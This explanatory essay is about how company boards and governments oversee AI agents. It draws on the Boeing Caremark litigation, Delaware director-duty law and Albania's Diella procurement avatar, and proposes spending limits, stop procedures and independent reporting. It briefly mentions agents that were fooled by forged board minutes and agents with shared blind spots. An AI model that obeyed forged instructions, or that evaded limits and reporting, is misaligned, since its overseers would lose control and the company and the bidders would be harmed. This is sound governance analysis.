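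On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, first wrote to the directors a week later. He told them the fleet was safe and did not mention the software. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about it, he called the article "categorically false". Meanwhile, the US aviation regulator had estimated that, without a correction, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years.

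In December the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own. On 10 March a second plane crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The board did not discuss grounding the aircraft until after the regulator had grounded it.

The directors learned about the problem mainly from the person whose management was in question. A board is in the same position when an AI agent writes its own monthly report, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead.

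### Missing minutes and a settlement

Zurn also found it reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", as the law firm Weil (2021) points out. If the documents a company hands over don't show that directors discussed safety, a court may assume at this stage that they never did. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that stockholders can usually demand, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. Stockholders may now find it harder to obtain emails like Muilenburg's, which makes the minutes even more important.

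She allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both Caremark grounds. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the board could still decide whether to sue them. She also dismissed a claim about the terms of Muilenburg's departure. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher, so the court never held a trial on whether the directors had broken their duty.

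### Why liability remains hard to prove

*Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains that stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones, and Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that the court treated a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty. Jones Day quotes the courts' description of oversight claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

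Marchand and Boeing are also unusual cases. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (*Boeing*, 2021) place them in a series of product-safety rulings in which independent directors, as well as managers, may be personally liable. People had died in both cases. Courts have been much less willing to punish boards for ordinary business losses. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to oversee the bank's exposure to risky mortgages.

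If an agent spent heavily on stock nobody wanted, the loss would therefore probably count as a business risk, and the company's directors would not be liable. They would be more likely to be held liable if the agent ran a food factory and they had never set up a way to receive reports of contamination. Even a poor reporting system might protect them, since the first ground requires a complete failure to set one up. A board can meet Delaware's minimum standard for directors' conduct without meaningful control of an agent.

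### Settled law and arguments about AI agents

It is settled that directors must be human, that they may delegate, and that they must try in good faith to oversee the company's central risks. It seems a short step from Marchand and Boeing to say that a company whose agent runs its main business must oversee the agent, but neither case concerned an AI agent, and the courts did not decide that question.

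It is less clear whether directors can rely on an AI agent's reports. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports by officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is not an officer or an employee. Its reports might still count as company records, or as the work of the officer who passes them on, but a cautious board would not depend on either interpretation.

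*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, applies the law and economics of human agents to AI. AI agents raise the same problems as human ones: they know things their principals don't, they have discretion, and they may not be loyal. But Kolt argues that monitoring and incentives may fail when people cannot interpret an agent's decisions and the agent acts at great speed and scale. If he is right, directors could set up an honest system of monthly reports, satisfy Delaware law and still learn of a problem weeks too late. His argument is stronger for software as fast as Knight Capital's router than for an agent that signs a few shop contracts a week.

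### Albania's virtual minister

Rama presented Diella as a remedy for corruption in government purchasing. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it appears as a woman in traditional dress.

The legal documents give Diella a more modest role. A presidential decree of 12 September 2025 gave Prime Minister Rama "responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, the president's office explained that this clause assigned a specific function to Rama. The cabinet that the president approved three days later had no separate entry for Diella, and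 the Albanian Government's list of ministers includes the system only as one of Rama's responsibilities. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, according to DW. Delaware has a similar requirement for company directors.

So Rama is legally responsible for creating Diella and keeping it running. It is less clear who would answer for a particular mistake, such as rejecting a valid bid. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that Albanian law does not define how AI may operate or who is accountable for what it does. Andon Labs' position is clearer, because it legally employs everyone its shop agent hires.

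Rama also lacks the distance from which a company board is supposed to judge its chief executive's projects, because he launched the system and has a political interest in its success. Parliament could provide that distance, but its first session on Diella went badly. The avatar's video address to lawmakers on 18 September described it as "not here to replace people, but to help them", and opposition members protested and walked out (Fortune, 2025). Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy.

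### What Diella decides

Under the plan described by McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, Diella would help draft the terms of each tender, including who may bid and the maximum price, and would check that bidders' documents are complete. The system would keep an audit trail, and a human procurement expert would review its recommendations at every stage before they became official, which for other agents is called prior approval.

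The plan would leave Diella with influence even though a person signs everything. Eligibility rules can determine who wins a tender before anyone bids. Suppose a draft for a road contract requires ten years' experience with a particular machine that only one local company owns. An expert who checks each bid against the rules will find nothing wrong, and the company will win because of an unfair rule. To catch this, the reviewer would have to examine the draft itself and ask why the requirement is there.

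A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions. The government had not disclosed Diella's training data, its code or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, called it "just a chatbot".

Diella's role in procurement was still mostly a plan in November 2026. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message in which the avatar presented a new model of centralised purchasing and described procurement as a new task, after work mainly on services for citizens. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, the government will use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a file on each business so that companies don't have to collect papers for every bid. Rama said work on the system was just beginning. The Media and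 Information Agency's undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, says the economy minister aims to introduce AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year.

On 17 November Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, as the public broadcaster reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026). Gjoni is to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. The two systems could check each other, but Project Vend's two AI managers shared many blind spots. The government would need to show that Gjoni uses different information from Diella, or at least test it with deliberately rigged tenders.

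### How a losing bidder could object

Rama said in November that anybody with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. He presented this as a correction to the early impression that Diella's decisions would be hidden. Being able to inspect a file is useful, but a bidder who wants an unfair award cancelled needs a body with the power to order a new decision. Albania already has a Public Procurement Commission that hears bidders' complaints, and bidders can also go to court. In that statement, Rama did not explain how much of Diella's reasoning the commission or the courts would see.

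Losing bidders need to see the file before the contract is signed, while the government can still correct a mistake by scoring the bids again. Once the winner has started work on the road, correcting the mistake may mean compensating two companies. A short, fixed pause between announcing the winner and signing the contract would protect bidders whatever software the government uses.

Another concern is whether the audit trail can be trusted. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. An investigation does not prove guilt, but an audit trail helps an honest bidder only if the people with an interest in the result cannot edit it, so an organisation outside the agency should keep a copy.

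### Powers a board needs in practice

In August 2026 the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for people who build agents in state and local government. Its four principles are to define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. Small teams may not meet every goal, but under the playbook they should record which ones they missed and why. A board can use the same principles, but it has to turn them into figures, names and dates.

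The board could begin by setting two spending limits, one for any single contract and one for the total the agent may commit before a person approves more. Both limits should count the full value of a lease or supply contract. Software outside the agent should enforce them, since Knight Capital's account limit was useless because no program enforced it.

Some decisions should always need a person. A board might reserve dismissals, contracts longer than a year, the first contact with a regulator, and any change to the agent's model or limits. The board also needs to tell the agent how genuine board decisions will reach it. Agents can mistake forged board minutes for real ones, as they did at the Wall Street Journal, so a change should take effect only when a named person enters it in a system that neither the agent nor its customers can write to.

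The board should get reports from sources the agent does not control, such as the bank, suppliers' confirmations, the payroll and customers' complaints. Employees need a way to reach a director without going through the agent or the chief executive, which Boeing's engineers did not have. After the second crash, one of Boeing's directors, Arthur Collins, recalled that at the medical-device company Medtronic he had opened every board meeting with product quality and safety, before financial results. A board with an AI manager could open its meetings with the commitments the agent has made and the complaints against it.

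The stop procedure should name who can use it, including at night, and list what they must disconnect. Switching off the model may not be enough if scheduled orders still go out or a supplier has permission to charge the company's card. The company can only find out by testing the procedure, so a director could order a stop without notice on an ordinary working day and measure how long it takes to close the last account to the agent.

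American government agencies may be poorly prepared for AI agents. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that more than half of federal agencies are planning trials of them, while fewer than a third have a documented procedure for a kill switch. PYMNTS does not name the survey behind these figures, so they are only a rough indication. Agencies that do have a written procedure may never have tested it.

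Finally, somebody needs authority to bring back the fallback, and to spend money on it, without waiting for the next board meeting. The board of a shop like Andon Market could decide in advance that the senior person on duty may take payments after an hour without the agent.

These powers are of little use if the people who hold them don't attend meetings. In April 2019 Boeing's board created a committee to examine how the company designed and built its aircraft. The committee held eighteen fact-finding sessions, and more than half of them had only one director present.

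### How the reporting interval changes the loss

Suppose a furniture retailer lets an agent order stock and book freight. The agent commits $40,000 each working day, and the company loses 60% of the money spent on a wrong order. One day the agent misreads a product code, and from then on all its orders are for the wrong goods.

Under the loss formula, the error costs 24,000 dollars (60% of 40,000) a day until someone detects and stops it. The table shows the largest loss if the error starts just after a report, counting a month as 21 working days.

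| Reports | Longest wait for a report | Time to stop | Total delay | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 21 days | 4 days | 25 days | $600,000 |
| Monthly | 21 days | 1 day | 22 days | $528,000 |
| Daily | 1 day | 4 days | 5 days | $120,000 |
| Daily | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | $48,000 |

With monthly reports, a faster stop procedure saves only 72,000 dollars, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the report. With daily reports, the same improvement cuts the remaining loss by more than half. The retailer should therefore make its reports more frequent first and then practise the stop. The reports also need to compare what the agent ordered with what the shops sold, because a daily total of 40,000 dollars would look normal and the error would go unnoticed.

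A running limit on spending stops the agent even if nobody notices a problem. If the agent can commit only 200,000 dollars before a person has to release more, it stops after five days, and the loss cannot exceed 120,000 dollars unless that person releases more money without looking at the orders.

If an error starts at a random point in the month rather than on the worst day, the next report comes about ten and a half days later on average, and the expected loss under the slowest arrangement is $348,000. Daily reports and a one-day stop would reduce that loss by at least $300,000. If they cost $50,000 a year, they pay for themselves as long as such an error happens more than once in six years.

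### Whether directors know enough

Many directors know little about AI, so critics may doubt that they can supervise it. Boeing's experience partly supports that doubt. Zurn notes that many seats on the company's board went to political insiders and financial experts. A director who understood flight controls might have asked why the new software relied on one sensor, and might have been harder to reassure after the first crash.

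But most of the questions in the furniture example need no knowledge of AI. Any director can ask how much the agent could commit by Friday, who checked that figure against the bank, and when somebody last switched the agent off. Blue Bell's board did not need a microbiologist to ask whether the company had found listeria. Expertise matters more for judging whether the answers are adequate. A board can hire an expert for that, provided the expert reports directly to the directors. If the chief executive chooses and pays the expert, the board may again hear only what management wants it to hear.

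Small businesses have a harder problem, because one person may be owner, director and manager. The bicycle-hire owner cannot form a committee, but an accountant who receives the bank statements directly and can freeze the agent's card would provide some of the same protection for a few hours' pay a month.

### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

The other common objection is that a closely limited agent saves no work. PYMNTS reports that Virginia used agents to scan regulatory documents and cut the time to process permits by nearly 80%. Much of that gain would disappear if a person had to approve each step.

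How much limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on which ones the board chooses. Requiring approval for every purchase would make the furniture agent little more than an adviser. A running limit of 200,000 dollars interrupts it about once a week, and a buyer who already knows the shops might need an hour to read the orders before releasing more money. Daily reports do not interrupt it. Google's cooling system saved energy even within deliberately narrow limits.

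A spending limit can cost the company money when a good opportunity exceeds it. If a supplier offers a discount of 30,000 dollars on a 300,000-dollar order and wants an answer by midnight, the agent may have to turn it down. A board can reduce these losses by naming someone who can approve exceptions in the evening. It should also keep a list of the opportunities the agent missed. If the lost discounts total 100,000 dollars after six months, and the agent's reports have always matched the bank statements, the directors have good reason to raise the limit.
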